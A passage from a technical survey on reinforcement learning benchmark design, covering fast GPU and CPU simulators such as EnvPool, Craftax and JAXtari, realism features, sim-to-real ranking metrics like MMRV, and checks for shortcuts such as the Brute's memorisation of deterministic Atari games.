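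|---|---|---|---|
| Single thread | 4,893 | 7,914 | 4,640 |
| Python processes | 15,863 | 47,699 | 71,943 |
| EnvPool, waiting for every copy | 37,396 | 133,824 | 427,851 |
| EnvPool, not waiting | 49,439 | 200,428 | 891,286 |

Python processes gain little from extra cores. The server has eight times as many cores as the workstation but runs Python processes only 1.5 times faster. Running a separate EnvPool for each of the server's memory regions raised throughput to 1.07 million frames per second.

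Waiting for every copy of the environment is slow because each batch takes as long as its slowest copy. Suppose each of 100 copies has its own core, and a step usually takes 1 millisecond but takes 10 milliseconds 1% of the time, perhaps because the game is restarting. The chance that at least one copy is slow is 63%, so the average wait is 6.7 milliseconds. The average step takes 1.09 milliseconds, so the cores are idle more than 80% of the time.

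EnvPool avoids waiting for the slowest copies of the environment by running more copies than the network needs for a batch. With four copies and a batch of three, it sends the network the first three results and lets the fourth copy finish in the background. Weng and colleagues recommend two to three times as many copies as threads. With too many copies, some wait for an action, which wastes computation or makes learning less efficient.

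PufferLib, a similar tool, also lets one worker process run several copies of the environment. *PufferLib* (2024) recommends simulating well over twice as many copies as each batch contains, so that the network never waits for the slowest copies. The workers exchange messages with the main program only about once per episode, which removes another delay.

These tools run the original game code, so they change the task very little. When Weng and colleagues swapped EnvPool into existing training programs and kept the other settings the same, agents learned as much from each step as before. The main drawback is that the highest speeds require a server with 256 cores.

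### Rewriting the task for the GPU

The third approach moves the environment onto the GPU. The simulator, the network and the learning algorithm then form one program, so observations don't have to be copied between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU can also advance thousands of copies of the environment at once by applying the same calculation to all of them. Brax and Isaac Gym do this for simulated robots. Many newer environments use JAX, a library that compiles Python code to run on GPUs.

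The designer has to write the game in a form that suits the hardware. When Matthews and colleagues rebuilt Crafter as Craftax-Classic, one constraint was that JAX has to know the size of every array in advance. Craftax-Classic therefore always simulates three zombies, three cows, two skeletons and three arrows, and ignores any that are not in play. The original game has no such limit, although it rarely shows more creatures than this.

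When JAX runs many copies of an environment together, it also has to compute both branches of every "if". A simple program would therefore generate a new world for every copy at every step, in case its episode had just ended, and throw away more than 99% of them. Matthews and colleagues instead generate one new world for every 16 copies at each step. With 1,024 copies and episodes of 200 steps, about five episodes end at each step, and the chance of needing more than the 64 new worlds available is less than one in 10 billion. This roughly doubled the speed.

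### Craftax

Craftax-Classic was easy to master once steps ran quickly. PPO with a memory earned about 90% of the maximum reward in 51 minutes, using 1 billion steps instead of Crafter's official 1 million. Matthews and colleagues therefore built a harder game, Craftax. It has nine floors, 19 kinds of creature and 65 achievements, which earn 1, 3, 5 or 8 points depending on their difficulty. In early tests every achievement earned 1 point, and agents learned to avoid the dungeons because they usually died there. The game also shuffles the effects of its potions in each episode, so the agent has to rediscover them. One of the developers needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in a single run, so the game can be completed.

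Matthews and colleagues timed six environments on one machine with an RTX 4090, a fast consumer GPU. They measured speed during training, including the time spent on network updates, except in MineRL, a Minecraft benchmark, where they could only get random play to work. The last column converts their speeds into the time needed for 1 billion steps.

| Environment | Steps per second | Time for 1 billion steps |
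|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic | 405,618 | 41 minutes |
| Craftax | 266,961 | 62 minutes |
| Procgen | 7,638 | 1.5 days |
| NetHack | 5,628 | 2.1 days |
| Crafter | 1,580 | 7.3 days |
| MineRL | 133 | 87 days |

Craftax-Classic runs 257 times as fast as Crafter, and the harder Craftax runs 169 times as fast. But these figures are for the symbolic versions, which give the agent a list of numbers describing its inventory and the squares around it, whereas Crafter gives it an image. Matthews and colleagues also offer versions with images and report that the symbolic ones run about ten times as fast. If that ratio holds for Craftax-Classic, its image version would be roughly 25 times as fast as Crafter.

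Craftax has two official protocols, both with symbolic observations. Craftax-1B allows 1 billion steps, or about six years of continuous human play, and tests exploration and long-term planning. Craftax-1M allows 1 million steps and tests sample efficiency. Its runs can finish in seconds.

The longer protocol, Craftax-1B, separated algorithms better than Craftax-1M. In Craftax-1B, PPO with memory clearly beat ordinary PPO. None of three added exploration bonuses helped, and one, E3B, significantly reduced the reward. In Craftax-1M, all the algorithms scored about the same and learned only the most basic achievements. Extending a run to 10 billion steps barely improved the result.

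A run of Craftax-1B takes about an hour, so the example budget of 5,376 GPU-hours covers roughly 5,000 runs. The same budget covers one seed of Rainbow on 22 Atari games. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the simulator, because the Rainbow estimate assumes older GPUs and Rainbow updates its network far more often. Even so, a laboratory with eight RTX 4090s could run eight algorithms with 100 seeds each, as Jordan and colleagues advise, for about 15% of the budget.

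A fast environment does not guarantee careful tuning. For Craftax-1B, Matthews and colleagues tuned PPO with one seed per setting and changed one hyperparameter at a time. They searched more thoroughly on Craftax-1M because its runs were short.

Richer versions of the game are slower. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) extends it to several agents in the same world, and throughput fell with each added agent. Training four agents for 250 million steps took 57 minutes on an L40S, a data-centre GPU, which is about 73,000 steps per second. At that speed, the example budget would cover about 1,400 runs of 1 billion steps.

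### JAXtari and the problem of inexact copies

A 2020 program, CuLE, ran Atari emulation on a GPU, although it depends on outdated software and no longer works on modern machines. Weng and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic about Atari when they argued in 2022 that GPU simulation suits only environments made of matrix operations, which would rule out ordinary video games such as Atari, StarCraft II and Dota 2.

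Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote the rules of more than 45 Atari games by hand in JAX. An emulator has to draw every frame in full, but their environments draw the screen only when the agent needs it, usually every fourth frame, and directly at the small size the network uses. Researchers can also edit the rules, which makes it easier to check whether agents rely on shortcuts.

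On one A100, a data-centre GPU, JAXtari's games ran at 1 million steps per second or more. The fastest CPU-based alternatives, ALE-VectorEnv and EnvPool, reached at most 360,000 and 280,000 steps per second on a server with 128 cores. At four frames per step, the EnvPool figure is about 1.1 million frames per second, close to the 1.07 million that Weng and colleagues reported. JAXtari exceeded 100 million steps per second on some simple games when the agent received object positions instead of images.

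Training with PPO from images for 100 million steps took 32 minutes per game on average, and always less than an hour. Simulating the games would take less than two minutes of that at 1 million steps per second, and less than five at ALE-VectorEnv's speed. Simulation speed alone would therefore change the training time by only about 10%. The rest of JAXtari's advantage must come from keeping the data on the GPU and not needing a 128-core server.

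Comparing two algorithms on 15 games, with ten seeds each, would take about 160 GPU-hours at 32 minutes per run, or 3% of the example budget. Each run would cover 400 million frames, twice the usual number for Atari. An algorithm such as Rainbow would take much longer, because its network updates would still take up most of the run time.

These savings are useful only if the rewritten games pose the same problems as the originals. To check this, Delfosse and colleagues had a language model list each game's rules from the official documentation and original manuals, and a second model compare the list with the code. People then reviewed the results and played the two versions side by side. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo from blocks of ice, reversing the direction of an ice floe normally costs one block. The check found what looked like a mistake, code that waived this cost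 once the igloo was complete, but the original game works the same way.

Finally, they trained PPO on 15 games in both JAXtari and the ALE, with three seeds per game and 10 million steps per run. The learning curves from images had similar shapes, and the final scores were of the same order of magnitude. This is weak evidence that the two versions are interchangeable, because two scores can differ several-fold and still be of the same order of magnitude, and three seeds are too few to detect modest differences. They also tested only one algorithm, so the results don't establish whether JAXtari ranks algorithms in the same order as the ALE.

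Delfosse and colleagues do not present JAXtari as a replacement for the ALE. It covers fewer than the standard 57 games, so researchers cannot use it to calculate the usual median score. Its random numbers also differ from those of the ALE, and small differences in timing and collisions may remain. Researchers should therefore rerun their baselines in JAXtari instead of comparing its scores with published Atari results.

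Developers of a rewritten environment could test it more rigorously by training several unrelated algorithms on both the original and the rewrite, with at least ten seeds each, and checking whether the algorithms' ranking changes. Delfosse and colleagues' learning curves took 180 GPU-hours, so this test would be feasible on a few games.

### Speed in safety benchmarks

Faster simulation has also reached safe reinforcement learning, in which the environment returns a cost as well as a reward and the agent must keep the total cost below a limit. *CRAX*, for example, runs on MJX, a GPU version of the physics simulator MuJoCo. In this benchmark, a robot earns rewards for reaching goals and incurs costs for touching hazards.

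In tests by CRAX's developers, Safety-Gymnasium, an older benchmark that runs on the CPU, was faster with only a few copies of the environment. But it levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second and ran out of memory beyond 256 copies. CRAX reached 340,000 steps per second on one task and about 1 million on two others, 25 to 180 times as fast as Safety-Gymnasium. The full evaluation took two weeks on one H100, a data-centre GPU. The developers estimate that it would have taken almost a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

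The extra speed let the developers test more than the default settings, which reversed one of their rankings. On a task where a robot pushes a block to a goal, a method called FOCOPS scored 50 with the default settings, and three methods based on PPO scored 25 to 34. The developers then lowered PPO's clip setting, which limits how much one update can change the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. The three methods rose to about 81 and overtook FOCOPS.

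The developers also compared CRAX with Safety-Gymnasium, the benchmark that inspired it. In both, they trained the same type of algorithm to make a four-legged robot run below a speed limit, with ten seeds. The robot reached a reward of about 3,000 with costs close to the limit in both, but this took about 1 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. The simulators calculate contacts differently and the implementations of the algorithm also differ, so it isn't clear which caused the gap. The developers made the other inherited tasks harder, so scores on those are not comparable. MJX also lacks some of MuJoCo's features, including certain types of collision, which limits the tasks a designer can build.

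### Leaving out the pixels

Craftax's official protocols leave out images, and CRAX uses lists of measurements by default. Matthews and colleagues argue that exploration and memory do not depend on the form of the observation, and that images only add the separate problem of learning to see. This is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to test exploration. But the form of the observation can change a task's difficulty, as Conserva and colleagues found when they gave DQN both versions of the same games.

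CRAX's developers trained four methods on images from a camera on the robot and from an external camera. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images. On the other three, every method scored lower than with symbolic observations, and the constrained methods had more trouble staying below the cost limit. Good scores on symbolic observations are therefore poor evidence that a method will work on a robot that has to rely on a camera.

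A compromise is to use symbolic observations for most runs and offer the same tasks with images as a smaller test. The designer should report the two sets of scores separately, because an average would hide a method's failure on images.

### Algorithms that suit thousands of copies

GPU environments run fastest with thousands of copies, which suits some algorithms better than others. PPO collects a large batch of new data from all the copies, updates its network and discards the data. SAC stores past experience and reuses it many times, which fits less easily into a single compiled program.

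On CRAX's robot-arm task, PPO trained at 621,000 steps per second and SAC at 206,000, so a run of 500 million steps took 13 minutes with PPO and 41 with SAC. The two reached comparable rewards on the four tasks the developers tested. They would therefore look roughly equal if compared at a fixed number of steps, but PPO would have the advantage at a fixed number of GPU-hours.

The number of copies also affects the data an algorithm can learn from. CRAX's version of SAC stores the latest 1 million steps from 2,048 copies of the environment, or only 488 steps from each. Many of the tasks have episodes of 1,000 or 2,000 steps, so in those tasks the replay buffer never holds a complete episode.

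Short training budgets cause a similar problem. If 4,096 copies share Craftax-1M's million steps, each plays only 244. Successful games of Craftax last tens of thousands of steps, so no copy can get far into the game. Matthews and colleagues still found that large numbers of copies worked better at this budget, probably because the agents were learning only the basic achievements available early in the game. An algorithm tuned to use many copies at this budget may do well on Craftax-1M without being able to learn the later parts of the game.

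A designer can make these effects visible by asking researchers to report the number of environment copies and the scores after a fixed number of steps and a fixed number of GPU-hours. The baselines should include at least one algorithm that reuses stored data. Otherwise, later researchers may conclude that such algorithms are worse in general, when they are only less suited to the simulator.

### Whether findings from small environments carry over

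Shrinking a task is useful only if the conclusions also hold on larger ones. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) tested this by asking whether Rainbow's developers would have reached the same conclusions without Atari. Rainbow combines DQN with six improvements. The original study added each one to DQN and removed each one from Rainbow to measure its contribution. Obando-Ceron and Castro estimate that this took at least 34,200 GPU-hours, based on five seeds on each of 57 games at five days per run.

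They repeated the experiment on four classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and on MinAtar's five games. The slowest control task took less than two hours to train on a CPU, and a MinAtar run took 12 to 14 hours on a GPU. They used ten seeds per MinAtar game and 100 per control task, because the control results with ten seeds had been inconclusive.

Rainbow, which adds all the improvements to DQN, was still the best agent overall in the small environments, but individual improvements did not always have the same effect as on Atari. Distributional learning, in which the agent learns the full range of possible returns instead of only their average, had been one of the more valuable improvements on Atari. In the small environments, adding it to DQN sometimes lowered the score, as in Acrobot and Freeway, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes raised the score, as in MountainCar and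 Seaquest.

Results also differed between the small environments. When Obando-Ceron and Castro replaced Rainbow's method of distributional learning with a newer one, quantile regression, the agent did worse than Rainbow on the control tasks but better on every MinAtar game except Freeway. They suggest that the newer method may work better with networks designed for images, which only the MinAtar agents used.

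Obando-Ceron and Castro's most useful result concerned the choice of loss function for DQN, which nobody had tested properly on Atari. DQN is usually trained with the Huber loss, which gives large prediction errors less weight than the squared error does. In all nine small environments, the squared error worked much better, and with it DQN sometimes even beat the full Rainbow. They then compared the losses on 60 Atari games. The squared error with Adam, the optimizer they had used in the small environments, was clearly better than the original combination of the Huber loss and an older optimizer, RMSProp. With RMSProp, the Huber loss was still better, which explains why DQN's developers had preferred it.

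This is good evidence that improvements found in small environments can work in larger ones, but it is only one example. Obando-Ceron and Castro also knew what the Atari study had found before they repeated it, and they concede that revisiting a result is much easier than discovering it. The conflicting results on distributional learning show that a researcher using only the small environments could have dropped a component that helps on Atari.

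Checking the result on Atari also took far more compute than finding it. At five days per run, two versions of DQN on 60 games with five seeds each would take 72,000 GPU-hours, or 13 times the example budget. A small laboratory could instead check a finding on Atari-5 with 40 million frames per run. This fits within the example budget even with ten seeds for each version.

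## Deciding how realistic the tasks should be

A finding that holds on both MinAtar and Atari may still fail on a real robot, because Atari is itself a stand-in for the problems researchers hope to solve. Designers who want evidence about a real problem have to build some of its features into their tasks. Some features add almost no computation and others make each step thousands of times slower, so it is better to choose them one by one. A benchmark for heating control, for example, needs slow feedback, ageing equipment and limited data, but no camera images. A benchmark for a robot that picks up objects needs camera images and an accurate simulation of contact.

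### A checklist of real-world difficulties

In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) list nine difficulties they and their collaborators met when applying reinforcement learning to real systems. Their Real-World RL suite adds eight of the nine, separately or together, to simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite. They trained two leading algorithms for continuous control, D4PG and DMPO, with five seeds on each of four tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk.

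| Difficulty | How the suite simulates it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Limited data | Measures the return lost before learning levels off | DMPO lost more than D4PG on all four tasks |
| Delays | Holds back actions, observations or rewards | Action and observation delays soon hurt; reward delays mattered little below 100 steps, except for the humanoid |
| Many inputs | Adds random numbers to the observation | Three tasks still reached their best returns, sometimes more slowly |
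| Safety limits | Counts violations, such as a cart moving too far | Different violations occurred at different points in the episode |
| Partial observation and drift | Adds noise, makes sensors stick or drop out, and changes the robot's body or the friction | Faulty sensors cut returns; changes to the body often made a trained policy fail completely |
| Several objectives | Mixes the task reward with a reward for respecting limits | Violations fell, but too much weight on the limits ruined the task |
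| Real-time control | Delays actions, or repeats each one for several steps | Returns fell with more repeats; the four-legged robot coped better than the walker or the cart |
| Learning from logs | Trains only on data recorded from partly trained policies | D4PG failed on every task; CRR, an algorithm made for recorded data, learned two of the four |
| Explainability | Left out as too hard to measure | No result |

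In their results on limited data, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report at one point that DMPO was less stable than D4PG after learning, on every task except the cart. But they write in their conclusion that DMPO was significantly more stable. Their printed formula for instability also counts good episodes instead of bad ones. The finding that DMPO needed more data does not depend on that formula.

Most of these features add almost no simulation time. A delay needs only a short queue between the environment and the agent, and a user can add one by changing a few lines of code (Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold, 2020, *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges*). The extra compute goes mainly to additional training runs. Testing one feature at four strengths on four tasks with five seeds takes 80 runs per algorithm.

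Features that do little harm separately can do a lot of harm together. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues combined delays, noise, faulty sensors, extra inputs and changes to the robot's body at three levels of severity. At the easy level, actions and observations arrive three steps late and each sensor has a 1% chance of sticking for a step. The algorithms came close to their best returns when they faced each easy setting alone. The table gives D4PG's average return, out of a maximum of 1,000, with all of them at once.

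| Combined difficulty | Cart and pole | Walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1.3 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1.3 |

A designer who tests each feature alone would badly underestimate the difficulty of a task that has them all. The easy level is the most useful for comparing algorithms. On the humanoid, DMPO and D4PG scored about the same at the medium and hard levels, both near the minimum, so those levels don't distinguish them.

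The checklist leaves out accurate physics and camera images, which usually take the most computation. CRAX's image tests showed how much harder a task can become when the agent has to work from images. For physics, the designer can refine the simulation until the quantity the reward depends on stops changing much. Becktepe, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control*, did this for a layer of fluid heated from below, where the agent earns reward by reducing the flow of heat. A grid of 5,856 cells gave a heat flow within 2.3% of that from a grid of 23,242 cells, and they kept the coarse grid. An error of that size is tolerable if it affects every algorithm alike, but a designer should be wary of ranking algorithms whose scores differ by less than that.

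### Real images and real problems at moderate cost

*Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pineau, 2018) was an early attempt to add realism with little effort, by putting real pictures into simple tasks. It pointed out that the original code of some Atari games takes up less than 100 kilobytes, so even an agent that scores well faces a very simple world. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent moves a small window over a hidden photograph and tries to name what it shows. In another, it has to move to a given type of object in a street scene. Image collections come with separate training and test pictures, so these tasks also measure how well an agent handles pictures it has not seen.

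Zhang and colleagues also replaced the black background of Atari games with videos of driving cars. The rules stay the same, but the agent has to find the ball or the spaceship in a busy scene. This version is a weaker test of generalisation because they drew the training and test videos from the same 840 clips.

Zhang and colleagues also put realistic backgrounds behind simulated robots viewed through a camera. The backgrounds made no difference because the trained policies ignored the image and had learned a fixed sequence of movements, so Zhang and colleagues left these tasks out of their proposed benchmark. Before adding realistic images to a task, a designer can train a policy on blank ones to check whether agents need them.

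Other designers start from a practical problem. In *Gym4ReaL*, Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025) provide six environments, several of which use real records of demand or prices. They timed one episode of each on a laptop-class chip.

| Environment | The agent's job | Baseline result | Seconds per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | Release enough water to meet demand without overflowing | PPO beat four simple rules | 0.045 |
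| Elevator | Take office workers down at the end of the day | Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, beat three rules | 0.035 |
| Microgrid | Decide when to store or sell electricity | PPO earned more than four rules, but its profits varied widely | 2.8 |
| Robot feeder | Choose where to grasp objects and in what order | PPO beat a fixed action and a random order | 0.08 to 0.27 |
| Trading | Bet on the euro against the dollar | PPO and DQN did not consistently beat holding one position | 0.007 |
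| Water network | Switch pumps to supply a town | DQN beat the network's default rules | 73 |

At these speeds, 10,000 episodes take 70 seconds in the trading environment and more than eight days in the water network. Salaorni and colleagues attribute the slowness to the water network's simulator, which was not designed for real-time control. The computing time needed for realism therefore varies between tasks, and a designer should time a simulator before promising to include it.

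The baseline results are modest evidence that reinforcement learning is ready for these jobs, because most of the rules it is compared with are weak. In the dam environment, PPO is compared with rules that release a random, average or maximum amount of water, or follow a moving average of past demand. Records of human operators' decisions exist for the dam, and comparing PPO with those operators would have been more informative. The water network is a better test because its default rules respond to the level in the tanks. Salaorni and colleagues warn that strong scores in their suite do not guarantee strong performance in real deployment.

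### Tasks without a ready-made reward

All the tasks so far come with a formula for the reward, which real problems often lack. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that the owners of a system often don't know exactly what they want to optimise. Once an agent improves one measure, the owners discover others that it has made worse. A designer can partly reproduce this by combining several rewards and reporting each one separately, so readers can see the trade-offs an agent made.

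The MineRL BASALT competition, first held in 2021, used Minecraft tasks with no reward function. Each task, such as finding a cave or building a pen for animals, had only a description in words. Entrants could train their agents on recordings of people doing the tasks, and human judges compared videos of the results. This rules out agents that exploit a badly written reward, but evaluation takes people's time instead of computer time. If two algorithms are each run with ten seeds on four tasks, and three judges each spend ten minutes on every pair of videos, one comparison takes 20 hours of judging. Researchers can't repeat that for every hyperparameter setting. A designer could use a rough automatic score for tuning and human judges only for the final comparison.

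### Testing whether simulated scores predict real ones

Realism is worthwhile only if scores in the simulator predict scores in the real setting. The direct test is to measure several policies in both places and see how well the results agree. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu et al., 2024) carried out this test for robot arms. Its simulated environments, called SIMPLER, copy two common laboratory set-ups, and the policies tested had learned from recordings of real robots. The success rates did not need to match, because a simulator that ranks the policies correctly is enough to guide research.

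They report two measures. The Pearson correlation, *r*, shows how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line. If *x* is a policy's real score and *y* its simulated score, with averages *x̄* and *ȳ*, then:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no linear relationship. Li and colleagues' own measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), counts only ranking mistakes. When the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the gap between their real scores. MMRV averages each policy's worst violation over all policies, so 0 is perfect.

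Suppose four policies have the following success rates on a real robot and in two simulators:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| B | 75% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| D | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Simulator 1 ranks B above A, although A is 0.05 better in reality. A and B each have a worst violation of 0.05, and C and D have none, so the MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.025. Simulator 2 ranks C above B, although B is 0.35 better in reality, so its MMRV is 0.175. The Pearson correlations are 0.97 for Simulator 1 and 0.70 for Simulator 2.

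The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the policies, is 0.8 for both simulators because each swaps one neighbouring pair. But Simulator 1's mistake hardly matters, because the 5-point gap between A and B could easily be noise. With 50 real trials per policy, the standard error of the difference is about 8 percentage points.

Li and colleagues applied the two measures to six policies that control a Google robot as it picks up a can, moves objects next to each other, and opens and closes drawers. They compared SIMPLER with validation error, which measures how much a policy's actions differ from those in recordings held back from training.

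| Evaluation method | Pearson r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Validation error | 0.308 | 0.375 |
| SIMPLER with randomly varied scenes | 0.778 | 0.143 |
| SIMPLER with scenes matched to the real ones | 0.924 | 0.056 |

To match the scenes, they pasted a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the robot and drawers. They also adjusted the simulated motors until replaying recorded actions moved the arm along nearly the same path as in reality. Two less accurate motor settings raised the MMRV on the can task from 0.031 to 0.070 and 0.100.

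Adding only some of the visual realism could make the simulator's predictions worse. On the drawer tasks, a simulator with no visual matching had an MMRV of 0.087. Matching the background and the drawer but not the robot raised it to 0.142, and matching all three lowered it to 0.050. The experiment used only three policies, so a single swap in their ranking could account for much of the difference. Li and colleagues suspect that policies perform badly in scenes whose parts look inconsistent.

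The simulator also predicted a sensitivity to the arm's appearance that nobody had yet tested on the real robot. The policy Octo-Base succeeded 0% of the time with the simulated arm's original colours and 29.3% with one of the corrected versions, while the policy RT-1-X was less sensitive. When Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than RT-1-X's.

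The high correlation partly reflects the choice of policies. Three of the six were versions of RT-1 saved at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through and at the end, and even a crude simulator should separate a barely trained policy from a fully trained one. The test also covers only fixed policies. The algorithm that learns fastest in a simulator may not be the fastest on a real robot, and checking this would require training on both.

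Later studies suggest that a good result on one set of scenes and policies may not hold for others. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a system that runs tests on a real robot without human supervision, and compares it with SIMPLER on one existing SIMPLER scene and a new one built for a drawer. SIMPLER's scores agreed less well with human-run tests than the new system's did. The researchers had an interest in that outcome, but it is still a reason to repeat the check for each new scene.

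*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the Pearson correlation becomes unstable when policies have similar real success rates, as they do on a saturated robot benchmark. It recommends also reporting the Spearman correlation and the MMRV. *SimFoundry* (2026), which generates simulated scenes automatically, uses the Pearson correlation and the MMRV.

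*H2RBench* (2026) tests whether robots can learn from recordings of people, and computes a single correlation from 16 combinations of method and task. With so few data points, a measured correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.93, and the interval would be wider still because the same methods appear on several tasks.

Pooling tasks can also hide a simulator's mistakes in ranking methods. Suppose that in reality method A succeeds 90% of the time on an easy task and 25% on a hard one, while method B succeeds 80% and 15% of the time. If the simulator swaps the two methods' scores on both tasks, it ranks them wrongly every time, but the pooled correlation is still 0.95 because both methods still score much higher on the easy task. *H2RBench* therefore adds the MMRV for each task. A designer should do the same and treat the pooled correlation as evidence about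 the difficulty of tasks more than about the ranking of methods.

### Screening on a cheap suite and confirming on an expensive one

When realistic tasks need too much compute for everyday use, the designer can also offer a suite that needs less. Researchers can then try many ideas on the lighter suite and test only the best on the realistic one. Fluid control, in which an agent adjusts jets or heaters to change how a fluid flows, now has both kinds of suite.

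*beacon, a lightweight deep reinforcement learning benchmark library for flow control* (Viquerat, Meliga and colleagues, 2024) presents seven tasks that need relatively little computing power. The tasks are in one or two dimensions and keep only the most important terms of their equations. In one, a thin film of liquid runs down a wall and the agent uses small jets to smooth out its waves. Two tasks run on an ordinary laptop, three take longer but still fit on a laptop or workstation, and two need a good workstation. Viquerat and colleagues intended the suite as a first step before larger problems that would probably need a computing cluster.

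The compute-heavy suite is FluidGym, by Becktepe and colleagues, which has 13 environments in two and three dimensions, each at three levels of turbulence. One step takes between 0.29 and 52.89 seconds on an A100 GPU. The slowest environment simulates air flowing over a three-dimensional wing section, and the example budget of 5,376 GPU-hours would cover about 366,000 steps of it. Craftax runs that many steps in under two seconds.

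Becktepe and colleagues used more than 25,000 GPU-hours, 4.7 times the example budget, but ran only five seeds with the default hyperparameters. They acknowledge that this limits the comparison between algorithms. A laboratory that skipped the low-compute suite would have to base all its choices on results this uncertain.

A benchmark suite that takes little compute is useful only if its results carry over to more demanding suites. The measures used to compare a simulator with a real robot can also test this. The evidence in fluid control is encouraging but mixed. Becktepe and colleagues trained policies to reduce the drag on a cylinder in two dimensions, then applied them in three. These policies beat those trained in three dimensions on the easy and hard versions of the task and about equalled them on the medium one. For turbulent channel flow, policies trained in a small channel did much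 better in a large channel than policies trained in the large one.

In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) used BEACON for quick experiments and FluidGym as a more computationally demanding check. Instead of training neural networks, they had language models write short control programs, with the same number of simulation steps as the reinforcement learning algorithms. A program written for the easy cylinder task did poorly on the more turbulent medium version, scoring −0.62, but reached 0.24 after a little more searching on that version.

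Garnier and colleagues' main result is that their programs beat the best reinforcement learning algorithm in 8 of 13 environments, matched it in 2 and lost in 3. A realistic benchmark should therefore include, as a baseline, a good controller that doesn't require training a network. Otherwise researchers can't tell whether an algorithm has solved a hard problem or an easy one.

Suppose a laboratory has ten variants of an algorithm, and testing each one takes 100 GPU-hours on a lightweight suite or 2,000 on a realistic one. Testing all ten on the realistic suite would take 20,000 GPU-hours. Screening them on the lightweight suite would take 1,000, and comparing the best one with a baseline on the realistic suite would take another 4,000. The total of 5,000 fits within the example budget.

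Screening may discard a variant that would have performed best on the realistic suite. For example, a researcher using only small environments might have dropped distributional learning from Rainbow. Occasionally running rejected variants on the realistic suite shows how often this happens. If they do as well as the selected variants, the screening suite does not predict performance on the realistic one and needs different tasks.

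### The case against realistic tasks

A method can fail on a realistic task for many reasons, and a low score isn't enough to tell which one was responsible. D4PG's return of 103 on the humanoid with the easy combined settings could be due to the delays, the noise, the faulty sensors or an interaction between them. Zhang and colleagues made a similar complaint about Atari, where an agent may score poorly because it can't interpret the screen or because it can't plan. A researcher who wants to know how an algorithm works usually learns more from a small controlled experiment of the kind Jordan and colleagues recommend.

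Designers can weaken this objection by letting researchers turn each realistic feature on or off. With eight features, a researcher can run the plain task, the full task, each feature alone and the full task with each feature removed, which takes 18 versions instead of all 256 combinations. If removing the delays from the full task restores most of the return, the delays were the main problem. This works for features like those in the Real-World RL suite. It is much harder for a dam or a power grid, where the difficulties are part of the problem itself.

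The second objection is that few people can judge the results. A reviewer who knows reinforcement learning but not fluid mechanics can't tell whether cutting a cylinder's drag by 8% is impressive. Running the tasks also takes expertise. Becktepe and colleagues attribute the limited use of earlier fluid benchmarks partly to external simulation software that non-experts struggle to install and connect.

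Reference points in physical units help both reviewers and users. In the turbulent channel, a standard rule that pushes against the flow near the wall cuts drag by 20%. In Garnier and colleagues' comparison, the best reinforcement learning policy reached about 30%, and their program reached nearly 40%. Readers who don't know fluid mechanics can see that the policy beat the standard rule and that there was room for improvement.

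Realism also narrows coverage. Results on a suite of fluid tasks are weak evidence about trading or robots, and a suite with one task from each field, like Gym4ReaL, has too few tasks in any field to support a claim about it. The expense of realism is easiest to justify when the designer has a particular use in mind and can test at least a handful of policies there, as Li and colleagues did with their robots. It is also easier to justify for language-model agents that work with software, because the designer can often run a copy of the real program. Where no real test is possible, nobody can check whether the added realism improves the predictions, and the money may be better spent on extra seeds or a wider range of simple tasks.

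## Checking for shortcuts before release

A realistic task can still be a poor test if agents can score well without the ability the designer meant to measure. Such shortcuts are hard to see in a table of scores, because an agent that uses one scores as high as an agent that has learned the task. The designer therefore has to look for them before release, and can start with the simplest check, which is to test a policy that ignores the screen input.

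### Policies that ignore their observations

Because the original Atari games contain no randomness, an agent can play them from memory. Machado and colleagues describe the Brute, an algorithm written to exploit this. It stores a tree of every sequence of actions it has tried and the rewards that followed. It repeats the best sequence so far and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. In a 2015 comparison, it beat the best learning algorithm of the time in 45 of 55 games.

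Machado and colleagues ran the Brute and DQN on five games for 50 million frames each, with and without sticky actions (the 25% chance that the emulator repeats the previous action).

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
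| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

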